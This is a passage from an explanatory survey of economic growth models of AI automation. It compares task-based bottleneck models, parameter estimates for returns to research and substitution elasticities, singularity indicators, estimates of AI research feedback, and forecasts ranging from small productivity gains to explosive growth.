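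Tadepalli estimates the left side of each condition divided by β, so a value above one means the condition holds. The estimate for human bottlenecks is 3.45, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. For chips it is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The first estimate is based on measurements by METR, an organization that evaluates AI, of the length of tasks AI can complete. That length has doubled every four to seven months. If the estimates are right, AI is taking over research tasks fast enough, and the limit is how much work each chip can do.

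This is evidence against treating human tasks as the main bottleneck, at least in AI research, but it is weaker than the size of 3.45 makes it appear. To get from task lengths to the share of tasks left to people, Tadepalli has to assume a particular distribution for the longest tasks, which AI has not done yet. The model also includes only the chips that run AI researchers, not the computing needed for experiments and training, either of which could hold up progress when researchers are abundant.

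In the data-driven model of Farboodi and colleagues, by contrast, x falls over time, at least while the capital stock is fixed. In the same setting, when tasks are complements, letting data about one task help with others increases automation early on but doesn't change its long-run speed.

Benjamin Jones, a Northwestern University economist unrelated to his coauthor Charles Jones, studied bottlenecks across research as a whole in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). For example, a laboratory that could analyze any experiment instantly would still have to wait for cells to grow. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes this as an argument about Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of work that is hard to improve to take up a growing share of cost. Benjamin Jones also works with cost shares, so the static formula still applies. If AI became infinitely good at tasks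 that make up half of research costs, and σ between research tasks were 0.3, effective research input would rise by 35 percent. With λ at 1 and β at 3, technology would end up only 10 percent higher, because the bottleneck and the growing difficulty of finding ideas each shrink the gain.

### Is the model of tasks right?

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) replied to the January draft that its building blocks would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago, and proposed several changes. Coey conceded that "it takes a model to beat a model" but did not build one with these changes. The index can still show how much some of them would matter.

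In Jones and Tonetti's model, people and machines never share a task, but Coey suggests that they may do the bottleneck tasks together, which would mean a higher z_L in the equations. Raising z_L from 0.5 to 0.65 lifts the index above one if nothing else changes. It matters even more when 3 percent of tasks always need a person. With z_L at 2, that economy would grow by 2 percent a year in the long run instead of 0.2 percent. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.5 by introspection, to be consistent with the slow improvement of labor in past data, so this number deserves more scrutiny than it has received.

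AI might also make research more effective by helping scientists search and combine earlier work. Lowering β from 3 to 2.8 would push the index past one. Coey wants to separate AI ideas from other ideas, which suggests using the models with a β for each field. In those models, chips and software supply most of the feedback.

Coey's proposal to add "digital workers", whose number grows through investment, changes the model less than it appears to. If digital workers can do every task, the result is the same as the full-automation case. If they can't do the hardest tasks, they are another kind of machine, and the people who do those tasks still limit production.

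His point about the direction of research is stronger. In the model, a new idea raises the productivity of machines by the same percentage at every task, so it doesn't help at tasks where their productivity is zero. But real companies can choose which tasks their research targets. As other tasks get cheap, the remaining human tasks make up a growing share of total cost, and the reward for automating them grows.

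The blog Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but disputes the speed of growth. It expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, against 13 percent in the fastest of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios, and cites a later draft with σ at 0.2. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may still do for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that the economy needs in order to grow, because general-purpose AI, unlike earlier machines such as the combine harvester, can apply what it learns from one task to another.

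Most of this disagreement is therefore about robots. If machines could do general physical work as well as a typical person by 2030, x would rise far above 16 percent a year and the model's result would be close to Bayesian Investor's forecast. Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, can't rule this out. But the data show nothing like it in the previous 70 years, even as computers and the internet arrived, and the burden of proof is on whoever predicts a tenfold change.

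Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed list of tasks, although the economy keeps inventing new kinds of work. They treat inventions as new ways to do old tasks. For example, a tractor with satellite guidance tills the soil, which people once did by hand. If tasks are complements, adding a truly new task would create another possible bottleneck and could lower output. They also tried a version in which new goods need new tasks, and report that many of the predictions stayed the same.

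### How hard are the last tasks?

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh also study what happens as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning the ability to perform every task people can, but they track wages as well as output. They rank tasks by complexity and let machines handle increasingly complex ones. How wages and output change then depends on how many very complex tasks there are.

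If the distribution of task complexity has a thick enough tail with no upper end, people never run out of work, and wages can rise forever. Suppose the share of tasks above a given complexity falls by 30 percent each time complexity doubles, and the complexity that machines can handle doubles every five years. The share left to people then falls by about 7 percent a year without ever reaching zero, as in Jones and Tonetti's middle case. If there is instead a most complex task that people can do, machines reach it at a definite date. Korinek and Suh compare a business-as-usual scenario without such a limit to two scenarios with one, in which full automation takes 20 years or five and wages collapse in both cases.

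Wages can start to fall before that. Automation raises them at first, because people concentrate on fewer tasks and machines make everything else plentiful. But each newly automated task needs machines, and if automation outpaces investment, too many people compete for the remaining tasks and the wage drops to what a machine could earn doing the same work. The earlier condition, that each automated task must have more capital than each manual task has labor, now has to hold while the number of automated tasks grows. Faster AI progress can therefore be worse for workers than slower progress to the same point, because slower progress gives the capital stock time to grow.

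Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) questions whether the last human tasks have to limit growth. Restrepo assumes that enough computing power can do all economically valuable work, which he divides into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work is essential for growth to continue, while the economy can expand indefinitely without more supplementary work. As computing power grows, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some of the supplementary work.

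Output then becomes the sum of what computing power and people produce, so its growth follows the growth of computing power. The two are again perfect substitutes, even though the economy began with bottlenecks. A person's wage approaches the value of the computing power that could replace them. If a chip that could do someone's job would add $20,000 a year to output elsewhere, their wage approaches $20,000 a year. If the economy has a thousand times the computing power needed to replace every worker, labor receives about a thousandth of income.

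Restrepo and Charles Jones could agree on which jobs people will still hold in 2100 and still disagree about growth. If people always teach kindergarten, teaching is a weak link in Jones and Tonetti's equations, and growth falls to the rate at which teachers improve. If teaching is supplementary instead, the rest of the economy keeps growing and teaching becomes a tiny part of it. The outcome depends on what people want to buy as they get richer. If families respond to cheap goods by spending almost all their income on human teachers, nurses and musicians, measured growth will slow however capable the machines are.

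## Choosing parameter values and checking them against data

Most of the differences between the results so far come from the values of a few parameters. The returns to research, λ/β, largely determine whether automated research accelerates, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, determines how much the remaining human work holds back output. Economists estimate both from decades in which people did the research and machines took over tasks slowly. A modeler therefore has to consider how accurate each estimate is and whether it would still hold once AI does the work.

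### Returns to research

In steady growth, the returns to research are the ratio of two growth rates that economists can measure:

λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of R)

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues measured the growth rates of research input and productivity, defining research input as research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers. In chip research, input rose 18-fold over about 43 years, or 6.7 percent a year, while transistor density grew 35 percent a year, so λ/β is about 5. In the US economy as a whole, research input grew roughly three times as fast as productivity, so λ/β is about one third.

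Part of this gap comes from how progress is measured. If a chip's usefulness rose only with the square root of its transistor density, the same historical data would give a λ/β of 2.6. The value of 5 therefore applies only to a model that measures chips by computing power.

The formula also assumes steady growth. Suppose research input grows by 6 percent a year and technology by 2 percent, but technology's growth rate falls by a hundredth of its value each year. With λ at one, β is 3.5 instead of 3, and λ/β is 0.29 instead of 0.33. US productivity growth has slowed since the 1950s, so assuming steady growth may make the one-third estimate slightly too high.

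Ekerdt and Wu's correction for the declining average talent of researchers works in the other direction and is much larger. In the same example, getting from one third to their 3/5 requires effective research input to have grown by 3.3 percent a year instead of 6. Falling talent would then have offset nearly half of the measured growth in research input, which is a large effect to infer when nobody observes talent directly.

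### Why λ and β are hard to separate

Two growth rates can only yield one ratio. Yet λ and β affect the next few decades separately, as a jump in research input makes clear. Take the economy with 6 percent growth in research and 2 percent growth in technology, and let AI multiply research input by ten overnight. Afterwards research input grows at its old rate. This table compares technology with the path it would have followed without AI:

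| λ | β | Growth right after the jump | Gain after 10 years | Gain after 50 years | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 20% | 72% | 112% | 115% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 6.3% | 35% | 93% | 115% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.5% | 5% | 24% | 115% |

All three economies have a λ/β of one third and would look identical in the historical data. Yet AI causes a boom in one and would have a barely noticeable effect in another.

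To tell these economies apart, economists need a sudden change in research input, and such changes have been rare. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI companies randomly vary the labor and computing power they give research teams. They also suggest a cheaper option, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice both. These questions are meant to measure how well computing power replaces researchers, but the answer about doubling both would also give λ. If progress rose by 41 percent, for example, λ would be 0.5.

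### Estimates for AI software

For AI software, A is usually algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research input triples every year, because staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips 3.3-fold. The estimates they collect for efficiency vary much more:

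| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All of AI development, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All of AI development, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1.0. That is the threshold between acceleration and slowdown when AI does all software research on a fixed stock of chips, so the available data do not settle whether software progress would speed up or slow down in that case.

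They also cite *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) and *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) as evidence that β is above zero in software too. If so, software progress would not accelerate without further feedback, such as AI doing the research.

The estimate of λ/β also depends on what counts as research input. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and by one estimate OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for purposes other than final training runs. If efficiency triples in a year while staff doubles, counting only staff gives a λ/β of 1.6. If the number of chips also grows 3.3-fold, giving staff and chips equal weight lowers the ratio to 1.2. An automated laboratory with a fixed number of chips would have more researchers but could not run more experiments, so the higher value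 could badly overstate how fast it would progress.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) raises the same problem. The existing evidence does not settle the debate, so experiments are still needed. Whitfill and Wu tried to use changes in relative prices to estimate how well researchers and computing power replace each other, but their results were inconclusive.

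### Whether AI research will resemble human research

Even a perfect estimate from past data would describe research in which people are the main expense. American universities spend only about 4 percent of their research budgets on equipment and software. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2023) estimated an ideas production function from 151 image-recognition models, using each model's computing power and its authors' publication records. They conclude that a company doing research with deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would be about five times as capital-intensive as current US science and engineering.

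This matters because the economy can accumulate capital faster than it can add scientists. With κ as the exponent on capital in research and λ_L as the exponent on scientists, their model gives

growth rate of A = n · (λ_L + κ) / (β − κ)

They set λ_L at 0.4 and β at 0.5. If capital's share of research costs rises from 5 to 25 percent, κ rises from 0.02 to 0.13, and long-run technology growth rises from 0.88 to 1.45 times population growth, an increase of 65 percent. They themselves estimate that AI-augmented research would raise productivity growth to between 1.7 and 2 times its average over the past 70 years.

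However, a β of 0.5 makes ideas much easier to find than the economy-wide evidence suggests. If β is high enough that λ/β starts at one third, the same shift toward capital raises growth by about 40 percent. The direction of the result is more certain than its size, especially since it extrapolates from two image-recognition tasks to all of science.

### Substitution between capital and labor, and between tasks

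Most estimates of σ concern capital and labor in the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti take an average of 0.3 from Gechert and colleagues' (2022) literature review. They also cite Young (2025), who finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval (2021), who find 0.5 to 0.7. Trammell and Korinek rely on the same review when they put today's value at no more than one. In the 2017 draft of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus judged that the data did not show whether the value differed from one.

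The elasticity between tasks should be lower than the measured elasticity between capital and labor. Suppose wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines. If the set of automated tasks stays fixed, firms use 3 percent more machines per worker, so the elasticity between tasks is 0.3. But higher wages also lead firms to automate a few more tasks, which adds another 2 percent. The total increase is 5 percent, so the measured elasticity between capital and labor is 0.5.

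Jones and Tonetti therefore treat estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor as an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks, which they set at 0.3. That is reasonable if Young's estimate of 0.5 for capital and labor is right. If the average of 0.3 for capital and labor is right, the task elasticity must be below 0.3. Using Young's 0.5 as the task elasticity would be a serious mistake, since it would raise the gain from infinitely productive cognitive work from 19 to 50 percent.

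Jones and Tonetti find further support in the share of US private business income that goes to computers and related equipment. That share fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent even as computing power became vastly more plentiful, as expected when σ is below one.

The same test will be harder to apply to AI. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard CES result that the ratio of AI's income share to labor's is proportional to (w/p)^(σ−1), where w is the wage and p is the price of AI. If the price of AI halves relative to the wage, the ratio falls by 29 percent when σ is 0.5 and rises by 41 percent when σ is 1.5. In principle, an economist could estimate σ from the national accounts.

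Bontadini and colleagues explain why the accounts can be misleading. Many companies rent AI through cloud services, and the statistics often count this as an everyday expense rather than a use of capital. A few AI developers also account for most of the investment, so the totals mainly reflect how those developers operate. Companies also need time to reorganize before AI can replace much labor, which makes early estimates of σ too low.

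A more basic problem with using any of these estimates to forecast AI is that they are based on machines that could do only some of what people do. The models differ on whether AI will raise σ, and a value estimated from 1950 to 2023 cannot show which of them is right.

### How much past growth came from automation

In their accounting for US private business from 1950 to 2023, Jones and Tonetti start from total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that additional capital and labor don't explain. It grew by 1.2 percent a year, and they divide it as follows:

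TFP growth = baseline + capital share · (machine improvement − worker improvement)

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at the tasks they still do, plus any gains that affect all tasks equally. The rest comes from machines improving faster than people at the tasks machines already do.

The baseline is the growth of the labor-augmenting term b_L, 2.3 percent a year, minus the part that came from concentrating workers on fewer tasks. That part is x/(1−σ), where x is the yearly percentage fall in the share of tasks left to people. With x at 1.7 and σ at 0.3, it is 2.4 percentage points, so the baseline is −0.1 percent a year. Faster improvement in machines must then explain all of TFP growth. Since capital's share of income averaged 35 percent, machines must have improved by at least 3.6 percentage points a year more than workers did.

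This calculation needs an assumption about which tasks firms automate. Jones and Tonetti assume that newly automated tasks use at least as much labor as the average task people still do. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines. Arithmetic, for example, takes people a lot of time and was automated early.

They then ask what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but firms had automated nothing more after 1950. Because the tasks still done by people would have limited output, capital's share of income would have been close to zero by 2023 instead of 42 percent, and further improvements in machines would have added almost nothing to output. TFP growth would have been 1.0 percentage point a year lower, a reduction of 87 percent.

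By another definition, automation contributed nothing. A firm switches a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself saves no money. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts the contribution at around half. A cited share should come with its definition, version and starting year. For instance, if the starting year is 1987 instead of 1950, the loss is 50 percent in retail and 20 percent in the computer industry.

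The weakest part of the method is the estimate of x, the pace of automation, because there are no official statistics on when firms automated each task. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, rather than research assistants, to search the literature. It listed the tasks needed in each industry and estimated how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. They call this a "heroic measurement" and plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary.

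The results for private business change a great deal with σ and x:

| Assumptions | Baseline, at most | Machines' lead over workers, at least | TFP growth lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 0.4% | 2.2 points | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | −0.1% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | −0.9% | 6.2 points | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation half as fast | 1.1% | 0.1 points | none given |

If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the minimum loss could be no more than about 3 percent of TFP growth. Automation could still have been important to growth, because this figure is only a lower bound, but the accounting would no longer show that it was.

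A loss of 134 percent means that productivity would have fallen without further automation. The corresponding baseline is −0.9 percent, which implies that workers got steadily worse at their jobs or that the economy used its resources less and less efficiently. Neither seems likely over seven decades. With x at 1.7 percent, the baseline turns negative once σ exceeds 0.26, so either σ is low or ChatGPT's pace is too fast. This check is also relevant to the Jones and Tonetti abstract of February 2026, which put machines' lead at 5 points or more in every sector, compared with 3 in the March version. An elasticity of 0.5, as in their January draft, would explain most of that change.

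The exercise also assumes that machines would have improved just as quickly if nobody could use them for new tasks. But companies would then have had less reason to develop them, so the true loss could be larger.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Nordhaus checked more directly, by looking for signs that an economic takeoff had begun. He defined a singularity as growth of more than 20 percent a year. In his simulation, the productivity of capital rises by 10 percent a year and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, σ, is 1.25. Growth looks unremarkable for decades and becomes extremely fast after about 70 years, so he wanted signs that would appear earlier.

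He first looked at demand. If people spend a growing share of their income on the goods that improve fastest, growth speeds up, but only to a limit. He compared prices and spending for 89 categories of US consumption since 1929 and found that spending tended to shift slightly away from those goods, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. The share spent on information technology did grow, however.

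His other six tests concern production. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has updated three of them and added new indicators, for a total of twelve:

| Sign of a takeoff | Nordhaus, 2017 | Stanford tracker, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labor above one | Ambiguous | Dropped: hard to measure regularly |
| Rising productivity growth | Negative | Neutral |
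| Rising capital share | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital rising ever faster than output | Negative | Dropped: could move either way |
| Rising share of information capital | Positive | Mild to strong evidence |
| Productivity growth missing from the statistics | Negative | Dropped for now: no regular data |

Nordhaus projected the two positive trends forward. Capital's share of income had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000, and at that pace it would reach 80 percent around 2100. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year at about that share. The share of information capital would take more than a century to get there.

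The Stanford researchers were right to drop the ratio of capital to output. In the earlier AK economy with steadily improving machines, the ratio of machines to output falls from 4 to 0.54 over a century while growth accelerates to 35 percent. Nordhaus expected a rise because he adjusted capital for its quality, so the result depends on how well statisticians make that adjustment.

Of the twelve indicators in July 2026, six were neutral, four gave mild evidence of a takeoff and two gave strong evidence. The neutral ones included output growth and both measures of productivity growth. Real interest rates gave mild evidence, but an undated version of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker lists them as neutral. The overall verdict was "no decisive evidence" of a takeoff.

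The researchers compare each indicator with the range they would expect if it had only fluctuated around its 2010 level. They call the evidence mild above the 80th percentile of that range and strong above the 95th. An upward trend that began before 2010 and merely continued can therefore count as strong evidence, and both strong indicators, the capital share and the share of software and research in business assets, fit that description. If nothing had changed since 2010, chance would put two or three of the twelve indicators in the mild or strong group. Six are in those groups, but several of them measure nearly the same thing.

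### Is AI research already feeding on itself?

Cunningham and colleagues test for a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research, which they define as AI progress that keeps speeding up even when the number of human researchers and the computing power for training stay fixed. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one unit higher on this index than Claude Opus 4.7.

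Suppose one more unit of capability raises effective research input by x percent. Software efficiency then eventually rises by x · λ/β percent. Past models suggest that each percent of efficiency adds about 0.065 units of capability. The feedback sustains itself if one unit leads to at least one more:

0.065 · (λ/β) · x > 1

With λ/β at one, x has to exceed about 15 percent.

The estimate of the actual x starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 units higher, and Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 units is 9 percent per unit, well below 15 percent.

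Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4 percent per unit. Staff time is also only one input to research. If salaries are a third of research costs and the elasticity of substitution between inputs is one, making staff four times as productive raises total research input by only 59 percent, or 3 percent per unit.

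Two other adjustments could reverse the result. First, the 9 percent is an average, and AI's usefulness to researchers has probably grown faster recently. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight units, the recent figure would be 19 percent. Second, the threshold is uncertain, and falls to 7 percent if λ/β is 2.1, the highest value in the table of software estimates. But 2.1 may be too high, because research input has lately grown faster than the assumed threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. With an estimate of 9 percent and a threshold of 15 percent, it is a reasonable first guess that the feedback is still too weak, but there is a real chance that it has already passed the threshold or soon will.

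Better algorithms may also be useless without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is the computing power used for training multiplied by either that computing power or the quality of the algorithms, whichever is smaller. If computing power and algorithm quality both double, capability quadruples, and an economist would credit half of the progress to algorithms. If only algorithm quality doubles, capability stays the same. In such a world, the historical record would suggest strong self-improvement, even though an AI that improved its algorithms on fixed hardware would become no more capable.

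On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the money that better AI earns, which pays for more chips and data. Including it would make acceleration easier.

### What the 2026 data can distinguish

AI's part in research has grown quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026), which reports that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Favaro and Clark also report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers in a comparison of research decisions 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models.

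The thresholds in the models that combine chips and software refer to the share of research tasks that AI does, which neither figure measures. The figures don't measure x either, since an engineer who merges eight times as much code doesn't necessarily make eight times as much progress.

AI appears in GDP mainly as spending on construction and equipment. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts investment in AI data centers, hardware and networks at 1.4 percent of US GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share. But the Stanford tracker's July update showed no break in productivity growth from recent levels.

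The statistics may miss some of AI's effect. Epoch AI estimates that they understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they leave out most of the income that Nvidia generates in the United States. Bontadini and colleagues attribute about half of US labor productivity growth, and about half of its acceleration since 2017, to making and using software. But much of the acceleration in total factor productivity came from the software producers themselves. And in a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their own firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

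An investment boom is consistent with AI as capital, labor or software that adds to the stock of ideas, because companies need chips in every case. Total factor productivity (TFP) is more informative. If AI is ordinary capital, firms that use more of it produce more, but their TFP does not change. If AI adds to the stock of ideas, TFP should rise in industries that use AI without producing it. Nordhaus looked for such a rise outside information technology and found none through 2014.

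The time needed to detect a change in the growth rate depends on the size of the change. Suppose growth varies randomly from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and an economist wants the change in average growth to be at least twice its standard error. A rise of 5 points would be detectable after one year, and a rise of 1 point after nine years. In Jones and Tonetti's March simulation at the historical pace, income in 2040 is 3 percent above trend, which is an extra 0.15 points of growth a year and would take about 400 years of data to detect. The flat productivity figures of 2026 therefore count against models in which very fast growth has already begun, but economists can't use them to tell a slow acceleration from none.

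## Finding which assumption produces a published result

A single assumption can make forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ a thousandfold. A reader can find that assumption by building a simple version of the model, changing one assumption at a time, and seeing which change reverses the conclusion.

Four changes are worth trying on almost any model:

- The law of motion: AI can grow through investment, through research, at a rate the author picks, or only once.
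- Substitutability: production either can or cannot continue without people.
- The sector: AI can help to make goods, ideas or both.
- The returns to research, λ/β.

The first step is to convert the paper's notation and reproduce its published number. Erdil and Besiroglu, for example, write φ for the β used here, and in their second model α is labor's exponent of 0.7. Anyone who mistakes that α for the capital share will model a very different economy.

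### One economy, one change at a time

Take an economy with α at 1/3, a saving rate of 25 percent, depreciation of 5 percent and population growth of 1 percent. Output is Y = K^α · (A·L)^(1−α), people do the research, and λ/β is 1/3 (λ = 1 and β = 3). Each row of this table except the last makes one change:

| Role of AI | What changes | Long-run growth of output |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 1.33% |
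| Complementary capital | Machines become twice as productive, once | 1.33% |
| Single gain in ideas | A doubles, once | 1.33% |
| Automated research | Machines do all research, people still make goods | 1.5% |
| Substitutable capital | Machines make goods without people, with 0.4 units of output per unit of capital | 5% |
| Labor growing at a fixed rate | AI workers who make goods multiply by 10% a year | 10.3% |
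| Combined | Machines make goods and do research, and ideas improve the machines | No steady rate; infinite around year 70 |

The 10.3 percent is the assumed 10 percent growth in AI workers plus the usual growth in technology, so the growth rate a modeler chooses for AI workers determines the result.

The 5 percent growth rate for substitutable capital comes from the AK formula, 0.25 × 0.4 − 0.05, where 0.25 is the saving rate, 0.4 is the ratio of output to capital, and 0.05 is the depreciation rate. The ratio is roughly today's in the US, where output is $29 trillion and capital is $70 trillion. Growth of 30 percent would require a ratio of (0.30 + 0.05)/0.25 = 1.4, three and a half times as high. Each unit of capital would then produce output worth its own cost in less than nine months. At today's ratio, people would have to save 87.5 percent of output to get the same growth.

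Even 5 percent may be too high. The $70 trillion is an estimate for 2019, and Erdil and Besiroglu pair it with output of $20 trillion in the same prices. That gives a ratio of 0.29 and growth of 2.1 percent.

Substitutability alone need not raise growth. In an economy growing at a steady rate, s · Y/K − δ already equals that rate. If machines then replace people and each unit of capital produces as much as before, the growth rate doesn't change. In the example, the steady-state Y/K is 0.253, which gives growth of 1.33 percent with or without people. After machines replace people, growth no longer depends on the population, but it speeds up only if each unit of capital produces more than before.

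The last row assumes that research receives a fixed share of output and that A initially grows by 0.33 percent a year. Substitutable capital alone gives 5 percent and automated research alone gives 1.5 percent, yet the two together give infinite output. Testing single changes would miss this, so it helps to run the test backwards as well, starting from the combination and taking away one assumption:

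| Change to the combined case | Result |
|---|---|
| People are still needed to make goods | 1.5% growth |
| Ideas do not improve the machines | 5% growth |
| People do the research | Growth keeps rising, but takes about 370 years to reach 30% |
| λ/β is 1/10 instead of 1/3 | Output becomes infinite around year 170 |

The first three changes prevent infinite output, while lower returns to research only delay it. This difference matters when reading the published forecasts, because critics of explosive growth often focus on the returns to research.

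### Forecasts of small gains

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which first circulated in 2024, forecasts one of the smallest effects. The method rests on a version of Hulten's theorem, which holds that a small cost saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity by the saving times that part's share of GDP. This gives

TFP gain over ten years = (GDP share of exposed tasks) × (share of those tasks where AI pays) × (labor cost saving) × (labor share)

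With Acemoglu's inputs, that is 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57, or 0.7 percent. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) warns that this is the total for the decade. The yearly gain is 0.07 percentage points.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, keep the formula and change three of its inputs. They put exposed tasks at 60 percent, based on a study of the abilities a job requires rather than its individual tasks. They expect computing costs to fall by 22 percent a year, which would make AI profitable in half of the exposed tasks within ten years, compared with the 23 percent estimated for computer vision at current costs. They raise the cost saving to 40 percent by including a study of programmers that Acemoglu left out because its task was narrowly defined.

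Here is what each change does on its own, along with one that Aghion and Bunel do not make:

| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | Extra TFP growth per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 points |
| Cost saving of 40% | 0.10 |
| AI pays in 50% of exposed tasks | 0.15 |
| AI also gets 3.6% cheaper each year, relative to workers | 0.16 |
| 60% of GDP exposed | 0.21 |
| The three changes by Aghion and Bunel together | 0.68 |

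The exposed share accounts for about half of the gap between the two forecasts, if the changes are compared as multiples. It is also uncertain, because the 60 percent is a share of tasks and Aghion and Bunel have to assume that the share of GDP is similar. Their forecasts range from 0.07 to 1.24 points.

Other estimates made with the framework are in between or higher. Filippucci, Gal and Schief of the OECD get 0.3 to 0.9 points, according to their abstract, which the blogger himaginary quotes in *奇跡か伝説か?* (2025). *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's figure with an estimate of 0.7 to 1.8 points based on how people use Anthropic's Claude. That estimate uses the same accounting and is at least ten times as large as Acemoglu's.

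No choice of inputs can make this formula produce explosive growth. If AI were profitable in every task and saved all the labor cost, the gain would be 57 percent over ten years, or 4.6 percent a year, and then it would stop. Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small savings, so this calculation is a check on the formula, not a forecast. AI has no law of motion here, and the result resembles the single gain in ideas in the first table. The decade's gain can be 0.7 or 7 percent depending on the inputs, but long-run growth stays unchanged because the formula assumes a one-time saving on a fixed list of tasks.

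Two changes would reverse that. One is to let AI keep improving. Jones and Tonetti found that most of the gain from automation comes after machines replace workers, as the machines keep improving. The 3.6 percent in the table is the minimum lead of machines over workers in their March 2026 draft, with σ at 0.3. It adds an extra 0.09 points, which would continue after the first decade. Another version of their paper puts the lead at 5 points or more, which would add at least 0.13 points.

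The other change is to let AI do research, which Acemoglu's model leaves out. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* calls this omission the paper's biggest problem and argues that more capital-intensive research alone could double productivity growth. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that AI would multiply productivity growth by 1.7 to 2, which would add 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points to the US average of 1.2 percent. That is at least 12 times Acemoglu's figure, although research takes time to pay off and much of the gain could come after his ten-year period. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that they leave out research too.

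They also make a second forecast without the formula. Electricity raised yearly productivity growth in Europe from 1.8 to 3.1 percent in the 1920s, and digital technology raised it in the United States from 1.4 to 2.2 percent after 1995. If AI does the same, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to yearly growth. In both cases growth later fell below its starting rate, to 1.4 percent in Europe and 1.0 percent in the United States. This forecast depends on AI resembling those two technologies. Neither could replace a worker in most tasks, so the forecast doesn't apply to AI that can.

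### Forecasts of explosive growth

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) asks whether world output could grow by more than 30 percent a year before 2100. Davidson models AI first as labor, by adding robots to the workforce, and then as capital that substitutes for workers. In both versions, AI makes the work that people now do what economists call accumulable, meaning that more output leads to more of it. That restarts the feedback loop in Kremer's model, with AI in place of people.

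Davidson's assumption is easy to test because the report also covers the opposite case. In Davidson's account, labor stopped being accumulable around 1880, when birth rates began to fall. Davidson thinks it about 75 percent likely that recent growth in income per person ultimately came from population growth, which the United Nations expects to slow. Without advanced AI, growth therefore fades under the same theory, and Davidson calls stagnation highly plausible. Readers who reject the explosive forecast because they think AI will always need people should expect growth to fall below today's 2 percent.

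Erdil and Besiroglu offer three separate arguments, and a different assumption carries each one.

The first relies on increasing returns. If α is the combined exponent on all the inputs that investment can increase, output becomes infinite at a finite date when

λ/β + α > 1

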